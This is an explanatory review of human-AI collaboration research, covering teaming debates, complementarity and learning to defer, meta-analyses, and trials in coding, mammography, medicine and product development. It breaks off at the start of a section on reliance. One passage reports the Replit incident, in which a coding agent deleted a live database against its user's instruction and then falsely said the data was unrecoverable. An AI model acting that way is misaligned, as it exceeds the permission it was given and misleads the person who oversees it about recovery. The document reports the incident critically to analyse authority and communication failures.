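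### Language-model agents as collaborators

Unlike Overcooked agents, which cannot talk, agents built on language models can ask what their partner wants. Researchers therefore test them on office tasks where the person has information the agent needs.

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao and colleagues put a person and an agent in a shared workspace to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write up related research. Either can act or send a message at any time. The researchers measured whether the pair delivered a result, how good it was, and how the work went. When pairs delivered a result, real users preferred it to that of a fully autonomous agent in 86% of cases for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related research. This shows that agents benefit from people's help, but not that people did better than they would have done alone.

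Agents repeatedly communicated poorly, lost track of what had happened in the workspace, and misjudged when to act and when to leave a decision to the person. The National Academies' committee would recognise these failures.

Wu, Galley and colleagues think part of the cause is that developers usually reward a model for its next reply. A reply that asks a question is less useful right away, even if it saves time later. Their 2025 method, CollabLLM, simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the model for the eventual result. The simulated users in training may differ from real ones, but in a study with 201 people the method still raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

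Another 2025 benchmark, τ²-bench, gives a simulated customer some controls that the agent cannot operate, such as her phone's settings. The agent has to talk her through the repair, and agents did markedly worse at this than when they controlled everything themselves. Newer models have surely improved on these scores, but the 2026 study by Ruan and colleagues found the same weakness in coding agents, which noticed and adapted to a programmer's faulty instruction only about a fifth of the time.

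### The dispute over "teammate"

Ben Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate" for AI. According to Gao and colleagues, he thinks people risk losing control of AI that is designed as a teammate. He would rather designers built powerful tools that people direct, and used what computers do differently from people instead of making AI imitate a colleague. Responsibility would stay with the people and organisations that build and operate the system.

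In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) also object to the word "collaboration". They argue that it implies parties of similar status, each capable of intentional action and moral responsibility. An AI system may choose how to pursue a goal, but people set the goal, and they may not be the people working with the system. A worker's AI "colleague" usually belongs to the employer, whose interests can conflict with the worker's. This challenges the idea that such a team has a shared goal.

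Teaming researchers can reply that "teammate" implies interdependence, not moral standing. Human teams include both trainees and commanders, and a search dog belongs to a rescue team although nobody would hold it responsible for a mistake. Gao and colleagues want AI in the team but under human leadership, with people setting the goals and making critical decisions, which answers the objection about equal status. But their review also cites a stricter definition by O'Neill and colleagues. It requires people to regard the AI as an independent entity with considerable freedom to decide, which is the attitude critics worry about.

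In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database. It then wrote that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored, though Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

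Research on teams helps explain what went wrong. Lemkin thought the agent was working at level 5, where it needs approval, but the software let it act first and tell him afterwards, as at level 7. He and the agent had no shared understanding of which changes were forbidden, and the agent's false report about the data could have stopped him from recovering it. Someone who saw the agent only as a tool might have looked for a bug in its code and missed these failures of authority and communication.

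The word "teammate" is much less helpful for deciding who should answer for the loss. If a human colleague panics, we can ask whether she was careless, and she can lose her job. An agent loses nothing by apologizing, and its account of its own panic may not describe what happened inside it. Replit gave the agent access to live data, and Lemkin chose to use it. Unlike the agent, they could change that arrangement. Legal liability is a separate question. The conflict of interest that concerns Evans and colleagues hardly arises here, since both Replit and Lemkin wanted the database intact. It would matter more if an employer's AI system helped a worker while also reporting on her.

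On this evidence, the critics are right to object to the word "teammate", although the research done under that label is valuable. Everything that explained the failure can be described in terms of interdependence, authority and communication, without calling the agent a teammate. A hospital could use the same terms to plan handovers between a radiologist and an AI that reads scans, and still name the person responsible for each decision.

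## Complementarity: when a person and an AI can beat either alone

A hospital that has planned good handovers between a radiologist and an image reader still needs to know whether the two together do better than either would alone. Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021), in *Human-AI Symbiosis*, call this a valid reason for forming a human-AI team. Three ideas are easy to confuse here:

- The gain over the human alone is how much better a person does with AI than without it.
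- Complementarity is a difference between human and AI errors that would let the pair beat both members, if someone trusted each of them in the right cases.
- Synergy is a result in which the pair actually does better than the better of the two.

Suppose the radiologist is right on 65% of difficult scans, the image reader on 70%, and the radiologist using the image reader on 68%. She gains 3 percentage points, but there is no synergy, because the image reader is more accurate alone. When an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can easily improve by following its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then take part at all, unless there are ethical or legal reasons. Many papers, including *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), also use "complementarity" for what is called synergy here.

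### Counting who is right

Suppose the radiologist and the image reader judge the same scans without seeing each other's answers. The table gives invented results for two versions of the image reader.

| | First AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 60% |
| Only the AI right | 15% | 30% |
| Only the radiologist right | 10% | 2% |
| Neither right | 20% | 8% |
| **AI's accuracy** | 70% | 90% |
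| **Radiologist's accuracy** | 65% | 62% |
| **Ceiling** | 80% | 92% |

The ceiling is the score someone would get by choosing the correct answer whenever the radiologist or the AI gives it. With the first AI it is 80%, 10 points above the AI's own score. Those 10 points are the scans that only the radiologist gets right. In general, choosing between two parties' answers can improve on the better party's score by at most the share of cases that only the weaker party gets right.

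Routing means deciding case by case whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. With the first AI, exactly one of the two is right on 25 of every 100 scans. The AI is right on 15 of those 25, so routing beats the AI alone only if it picks the right answer on more than 60% of them. The stronger AI is right on 30 of the 32 scans where exactly one of the two is right, so routing has to pick correctly on more than 93.75% of them.

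A routing system that helped with the first AI can therefore do harm after an upgrade. Suppose it finds half of the scans that only the radiologist gets right, and wrongly overrides the AI on a tenth of those that only the AI gets right. With the first AI, it gains 5 points and loses 1.5, raising the score from 70% to 73.5%. With the upgraded AI, it gains 1 point and loses 3, lowering the score from 90% to 88%.

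The available gain can never exceed the AI's error rate. How fast the gain shrinks depends on which cases the AI learns to get right. If the first AI had reached 90% by learning to read the scans that neither party could read before, only the radiologist would still read the other 10% correctly. The ceiling would be 100%, and routing would have to be right in about 78% of disagreements. Even a small gain may be worth having if the 2% of scans that only she reads correctly include tumours the AI misses.

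*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied this accounting to real answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI. An AI model was right on 65.3% of them and committees of three people on 62.5%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0%. Routing needed to be right in about 55% of disagreements to beat the model, but the methods the researchers tested added almost nothing on average. The potential gain is probably larger here than in most work, because the researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

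All these figures apply only if the person answers independently. Suppose the radiologist sees the first AI's answer and copies it in a random half of the cases where they disagree. Her accuracy rises from 65% to 67.5%, so the hospital records a gain over the human alone. But the share of scans that only she gets right falls from 10% to 5%, and the ceiling falls from 80% to 75%.

### Learning when to defer

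To route cases well, a system has to predict whether the person or the model will be right. In an older technique called rejection learning, the model hands off any case where its confidence is too low, regardless of who will decide it instead. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the person's errors on the cases she receives.

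Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify them itself, even when its confidence is low. It should also pass on more cases of an illness that the doctor knows well. They apply the same reasoning to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often on patients in that group.

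Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises errors. The system should defer when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

where x is the information the model has about the case. The expert may know more, such as what the patient told her. The model cannot see this, but it can learn how often she is right about cases that look similar to it.

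Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model and the deferral rule together can work better than training the most accurate model possible, estimating the expert's accuracy separately, and comparing the two. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert already classifies the larger one perfectly, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. Trained by itself, the model is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. If it learns together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and rewards that answer when the expert was right. They expect the benefit to be greatest when data are scarce or the model is limited, so a very capable model may gain less.

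Researchers have since extended learning to defer to cover several experts and numerical predictions, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes. The main practical obstacle is getting data, because the system needs records of the expert's decisions together with the correct answers. Madras and colleagues found such records so hard to obtain that they simulated the human decision-makers in their experiments. The records also go out of date. Shi and colleagues criticise the standard method for treating a person's ability as fixed, when it changes with practice and with help from the AI.

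### Correlated errors and confidence

The more often two parties make the same mistakes, the less they can correct each other. If the radiologist and the first AI made errors independently, she alone would be right on 0.65 × 0.30 = 19.5% of scans. In the table she alone is right on only 10%, because both tend to find the same scans difficult. They are both wrong on 20% of scans, compared with 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% if their errors were independent. This lowers the ceiling on their joint accuracy by 9.5 points, from 89.5% to 80%.

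In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of correlation by having 145 people and five image-recognition networks classify 4,800 distorted photographs. The estimated correlation between two classifiers' underlying confidence scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65–0.75 for two networks. Combining a person with a network therefore added more new information than combining two people or two networks.

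The researchers also compared human-network pairs with pairs of people and pairs of networks. The mixed pair outperformed both only when the person and the network had similar accuracy. According to their model, the two would still need similar accuracy if their errors were completely uncorrelated, although the gap could be wider. This comparison helps in choosing whom to ask for a second opinion, but it doesn't test synergy, which would require the mixed pair to beat the better of its own two members.

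Confidence ratings also improved accuracy, because they helped the researchers decide whose answer to favour on each image. On the most distorted images, the combined answers were 63.6% accurate without confidence ratings, 68.6% with the person's rating of low, medium or high, and 72.2% when the network's scores were added as well. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort, so this is one of the more practical findings in the field.

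It is less clear how to make an AI's errors more independent of people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derived the error correlations that a human-AI pair needs to beat both its members, and found that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect. The paper suggests that developers may have to address this during training.

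Correlation is most harmful when people ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines an AI's estimate with her own and neglects the overlap between them. The combination is more accurate than the AI's estimate alone only if the AI's precision (the inverse of the variance of its errors) is below a threshold. For example, with no prior information and a moderate overlap, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 1.6 times the person's own precision. Above the threshold, she would do better to use the AI's estimate unchanged.

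### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best partner

In learning to defer, the machine decides which cases the person gets. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) considers the reverse arrangement. The person sees the AI's recommendation, accepts it if the AI is confident enough, and otherwise solves the case herself.

A less accurate AI can be the better partner. Suppose two AIs each judge 100 cases and are confident about 50 of them. The first gets 48 of its confident cases right and 37 of the others, for an accuracy of 85%. The second gets all 50 of its confident cases right but only 30 of the others, for an accuracy of 80%. If a person accepts the confident answers and solves the other cases herself, the AIs' accuracy on those other cases doesn't matter. She accepts two wrong answers from the first AI and none from the second.

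How confident the AI should be before she accepts depends on the stakes. In the model that Bansal and colleagues use, a correct decision earns 1 point, an error loses β points, and solving a case costs the person λ points of effort. If she solves cases correctly with probability *a*, she should accept when the AI's confidence is at least

*a* − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never errs, the threshold is 75% when the effort cost is 0.5 and the penalty is 1. It rises to 95% when the penalty is 9.

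The argument is sound, but the attempt to build a better partner had mixed results. The researchers trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score and tested them on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected score, calculated from the classifier's own probabilities, usually rose, but the score from actual outcomes fell on all four real datasets with both types of classifier. The researchers also simulated the person as perfectly rational and always right. The experiments therefore show that accuracy is the wrong target, but they don't show how to train a classifier for the right one.

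### Limits on combining two opinions

A fixed rule for combining a person's and an AI's predictions can do worse than the less accurate of the two, even when both give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that when either says 30%, the answer turns out to be yes 30% of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. The theorem applies to any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, such as following whichever party is more confident, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

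An invented set of 20 scans shows how this can happen.

| Scans | AI's estimate of a tumour | Radiologist's estimate | Scans with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 30% | 3 |
| 5 | 30% | 60% | 3 |
| 5 | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 5 | 30% | 0% | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the radiologist says 30% on ten scans, and three of them have a tumour. Each party alone is right on 15 of the 20 scans. Following the more confident party is right on only 14, because 30% is further from even odds than 60%, so the answer is always "no tumour". Averaging the two estimates gives the same answers.

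The rule fails because the radiologist's 30% means different things depending on the AI's estimate. Among the scans the radiologist puts at 30%, three out of five have a tumour when the AI's estimate is 60%, and none do when it is 0%. Somebody with past records of both parties' estimates and the outcomes could learn to answer "tumour" whenever one estimate is 60% and the other 30%, and would be right on 16 scans. Learning to defer requires this kind of data, and the theorem shows why. The theorem implies only that calibration alone cannot guarantee success, not that combining opinions usually fails.

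The theorem has one exception. Following a calibrated party is always safe when that party is completely certain. A hospital could therefore let one party make the decisions and have the other override only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may be wrong for precisely the cases where the two disagree.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives a different impossibility result for yes-or-no questions. It applies to any rule whose combined estimate lies between the two original ones, as an average does. If there is a tumour and the parties put the chance of one at 60% and 80%, no number in between is closer to the truth than 80%. Such a rule therefore cannot beat the better estimate in any individual case. Beating it in every case is a much stricter test than synergy, which only requires the pair to do better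 overall. Other rules can go outside the range. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common and two parties with independent evidence both say 80%, the correct combined estimate is about 94%.

### What accuracy leaves out

A hospital that considered only accuracy would probably stop using the radiologist once the stronger AI arrived, since routing would have to pick the right answer in almost 94% of disagreements to justify keeping her. But it may still need her, partly because somebody has to answer for a missed tumour. She cannot fairly do so for scans that a routing system never showed her. Routing by the AI's confidence also prevents her from correcting the mistakes it makes confidently, which are the most dangerous. Letting her overrule the AI on any scan might slightly increase errors while giving her much more control.

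The accounting also treats every error as equally bad. A false alarm usually means another scan and a few anxious days for the patient, while a missed tumour can kill her. Designers can include such differences in the score, as Bansal and colleagues do with the penalty for errors and Madras and colleagues do with a term for unfairness between groups. Someone still has to choose the weights, and data on who was right can't determine them. Some decisions have no correct answer to score against, such as whether a frail patient should have an operation, which depends partly on what she wants from the time she has left.

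Finally, the ceiling assumes that the pair must choose between two finished answers, so it treats the 20% of scans that neither reads correctly as lost. But *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that a team can reach an answer that neither member proposed. For example, the image reader might mark a faint shadow but misclassify it. The radiologist, who would have overlooked the shadow, might then use the patient's history to recognise it as an old fracture. Routing could not produce that answer, because neither had it alone.

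## What experiments and field trials show about joint performance

The calculations for the radiologist and the image reader show how much a pair could gain, but they don't establish whether real pairs achieve that gain. Across hundreds of experiments, people with AI did better on average than people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. Field trials in software, medicine and office work seldom test the AI alone, so most can show a gain over the human alone but can't show synergy, where the pair does better than either the human or the AI alone.

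### Two reviews of the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Some experiments measure accuracy and others speed or quality, so researchers convert each result to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

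In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 1,955 such effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Their earlier paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), did the same for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which mostly used non-generative AI. Both papers call the gain over the human alone "human augmentation". In the table, a negative g means that the pair did worse.

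| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the shortfall against the better of the human or the AI alone is unlikely to be specific to older AI. The shortfall is less certain for generative AI because only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone, and those 54 may differ from the rest in other ways. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

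Both averages may be somewhat exaggerated. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over the human alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The comparison with the better party has a different bias, because researchers use the same scores to identify the better party and to compare it with the pair. If the person and the AI are equally good, the pair is compared with whichever scored higher by chance. This matters most in small experiments with closely matched parties.

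The 2026 analysis also depends on AI for its own findings. OpenAI models searched for studies, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. An Anthropic model then rechecked a random sample of 30 papers from each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers from each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. These audits suggest that the extracted numbers are accurate, but 30 papers are too few to show how many eligible studies the system missed among thousands.

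The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments published in English. Peer review is slow, so most of the models in these experiments are well behind current ones. Newer models would probably help people more, but it would also be harder for a person working with one to outperform the model alone. The shortfall might therefore be larger today, unless people have become better at working with AI or developers have made it easier to work with.

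### When the pair beats both members

In work covered by the 2024 analysis, one research team ran almost the same experiment on two tasks and got opposite results. Participants saw an AI's answer, sometimes with a note on how accurate the AI was on that type of case, and then gave their own. Both tasks had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
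|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by 9 points on the birds, but only the bird task produced synergy. The AI alone was better at detecting fake reviews than people working with it.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Thomas Malone made the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They must have been right about some reviews the AI got wrong, but mostly by luck, so they had no way of knowing when to overrule it. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because comparing overall accuracy does not show how participants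 chose between the AI's judgment and their own.

The same pattern appears across the 2024 analysis. Human-AI pairs beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended heavily on how well they judged when to follow it.

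Results also varied by type of task. Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, had an average g of −0.27 relative to the better of the person or the AI alone. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, had an average of 0.19. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since it came from only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit collaboration because some parts need insight and others are routine. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each did the whole task and then had to settle their disagreements.

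Joint performance may improve when each party does the parts of a task that it does best. The 2024 analysis had just three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with a larger gain over the human alone (p = 0.005) and a better result relative to the stronger party (p = 0.031). This is the most useful lead in either paper, because managers can change how they divide work more easily than who is better at it.

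The evidence for this finding is still weak. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments, one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests. The second result would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for even two tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

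The two analyses differ on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers, and the researchers suggested studying explanations less. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger gain over the human alone (p = 0.002). Explanations from language models may be more useful than those from older systems. But explanations could also produce this gain by persuading people to follow a good AI more often, without helping them notice its mistakes.

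A more basic objection is that averages are the wrong measure. In the journal's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, a reviewer argued that people stay involved in high-stakes work to catch rare, serious errors. An error rate of 1%, or even 0.1%, can cripple a software system. The researchers accepted in the published paper that it may be worth keeping a person who prevents such errors, even if that person lowers average performance. This is a good reason not to remove people because of a negative g, but it isn't evidence that people do catch rare errors, and few experiments are large enough to test whether they do.

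### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

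When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another developer usually reviewed the finished code, and the recorded time included making any changes the reviewer asked for. AI therefore counted as helping only if developers finished tasks they had chosen themselves to the project's usual standard in less time, which is a stricter test than whether they wrote more code.

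Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

The slowdown is more surprising because the developers were free to ignore the AI. They must have sometimes used it where it slowed them down, and their estimates suggest that they didn't notice. Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations similarly tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

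The trial did not test AI alone, but METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a separate test in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the same projects. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its solutions in detail and found none ready to use. Each had several faults, such as missing documentation or too few tests.

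The developers were therefore clearly better than the AI, and programming is mostly a creation task. The 2024 meta-analysis found both conditions favourable, yet AI slowed the work. Results varied so widely between experiments in both meta-analyses that their averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

METR estimated that the agent's solutions would need 42 minutes of repairs on average, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves. If the repair estimate is accurate, a developer could have saved time by starting from the agent's attempt, which conflicts with the trial's result. However, METR calls its estimates very rough, and they may not include the time a developer spends instructing an agent, waiting for it and reading its output.

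METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers about 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers about 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

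METR thinks the real savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

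Developers also had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR considers the data an unreliable measure of the current effect and is redesigning the study. It would be wrong to cite the 19% slowdown as the effect of today's tools or to say that METR has measured a speed-up.

### Does faster coding lead to more useful software?

Even a reliable measure of speed would not show whether faster coding produces more software that people want. Several field studies found that developers with AI produced 14–51% more output, measured in lines of code, saved changes or contributions submitted for review. Becker and colleagues point out that all of these measures can rise without more work getting done. AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or developers may split one contribution into several.

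Google's DORA research programme linked AI adoption to faster delivery of changes but less stable releases in its 2025 survey of software teams. Some of the extra releases may therefore repair earlier ones. These links are only correlations, and teams that adopt AI may differ from other teams in other ways.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to try to separate AI's effect on their speed from its effect on the value of their work. Respondents typically said that AI had tripled their speed but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. Suppose a researcher normally completes an analysis worth 10 points in a day. With AI, she also builds a dashboard that day, which would otherwise have taken her two more days but is worth only 1 point. Her speed has tripled, because she has done three days' work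 in one, but the value of her work has risen by only 10%.

The reported gains in value are probably too high as well. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest increases of any group. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

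The survey suggests why speed is a poor measure of how much more good software exists because of AI. When AI greatly reduces the effort some tasks take, people do more of them, including tasks that weren't worth doing before. The survey can't be used to estimate the increase in good software itself.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can safely reduce radiologists' work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, the AI assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. This design combines a division of labour with advice, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

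The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the new arrangement would miss more cancers. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. They decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than normal.

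Screening with AI passed the non-inferiority test. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so its upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the trial also found more cancers at screening with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group. They had 44.2% less reading to do, and false alarms did not increase significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the gain became clear only in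 the full trial.

The benefit to the women is harder to judge. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Later screening would probably have found some of the additional cancers, so finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

The same uncertainty affects the trial's sensitivity figures, which were 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the additional cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and much less from having fewer interval cancers.

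MASAI had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show synergy. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, assessed AI as the only reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), while AI and one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. Radiologists still discussed the scans AI had flagged before recalling any women, so AI was not working entirely alone. The pair seems to have done slightly better than AI, but the intervals overlap, and the study mainly aimed to show that neither arrangement was worse than two radiologists.

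In the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. Hospitals where two radiologists read each scan can use AI to reduce their workload, while those with one reader per scan are more likely to use it to find cancers that the reader would miss.

### Physicians and language models

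In medicine, the clearest case of AI doing better alone than with a human comes from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

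Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so access may have helped a little, made no difference or done some harm. Their median score was only slightly higher with GPT-4 even though *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the model alone scored 92%.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* qualifies this result, noting that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory and that the trial did not show that overconfident physicians were to blame. The comparison may also have favored the model, because the researchers wrote the prompts for the model-only runs. The physicians had to decide what to ask, and many may not have known how to get a good answer.

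*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with 70 clinicians that tested whether changing how they worked with GPT-4 would improve their performance. An adapted version of GPT-4 and the clinician each assessed a case independently, and the system then commented on where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either of the scores with AI help.

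The redesign gave clinicians a clear gain over working alone, but no synergy. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the trial by Goh and colleagues because the cases and scoring differed. The gain still shows that the earlier failure was not an inevitable result of pairing a physician with a language model.

Another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what they would do for the patients in five cases. This skill differs from diagnosis because several treatments may be reasonable. An expert panel had agreed on how to score the answers. *Calibrated Reliance* reports that GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians who used it also took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were close to those of GPT-4 alone, so this trial also found no synergy.

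In all three trials, someone had already interviewed and examined the patient and written down the relevant findings. A language model works best with such a summary. GPT-4's score of 92% shows that a physician who has a good written summary could get much more out of the model than most participants did. But in a clinic, a physician also has to notice that a patient is short of breath, decide which question to ask next, and judge whether the answer is reliable, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace her there.

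### New products at Procter & Gamble

Office work seldom has a right answer, so researchers usually ask experts to judge the results. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues used expert judges in "The Cybernetic Teammate", a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a day developing proposals for real product problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

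The 2025 working paper reports the quality of the proposals in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and people with AI finished sooner. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals.

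The averages suggest that the AI partly replaced a human teammate. A second person added 0.24 standard deviations without AI and only 0.02 with it. A manager could read this as a reason to employ fewer people. However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%, which could matter more than the average if a company needs only one excellent idea.

The experiment measured success by expert judges' ratings of proposals written in a one-day exercise. From these ratings, the researchers could not tell whether the products would sell, or whether colleagues who had worked together for months would gain as much from AI. The results show that AI improved the professionals' proposals. But no group had GPT-4 write a proposal for the same problem by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much the professionals added to what GPT-4 could have produced alone.

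## Reliance on AI advice and the loss of skill

When a person makes a decision after seeing an AI's answer, the two together can do better than either would alone only if the person is good at choosing which advice to follow. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

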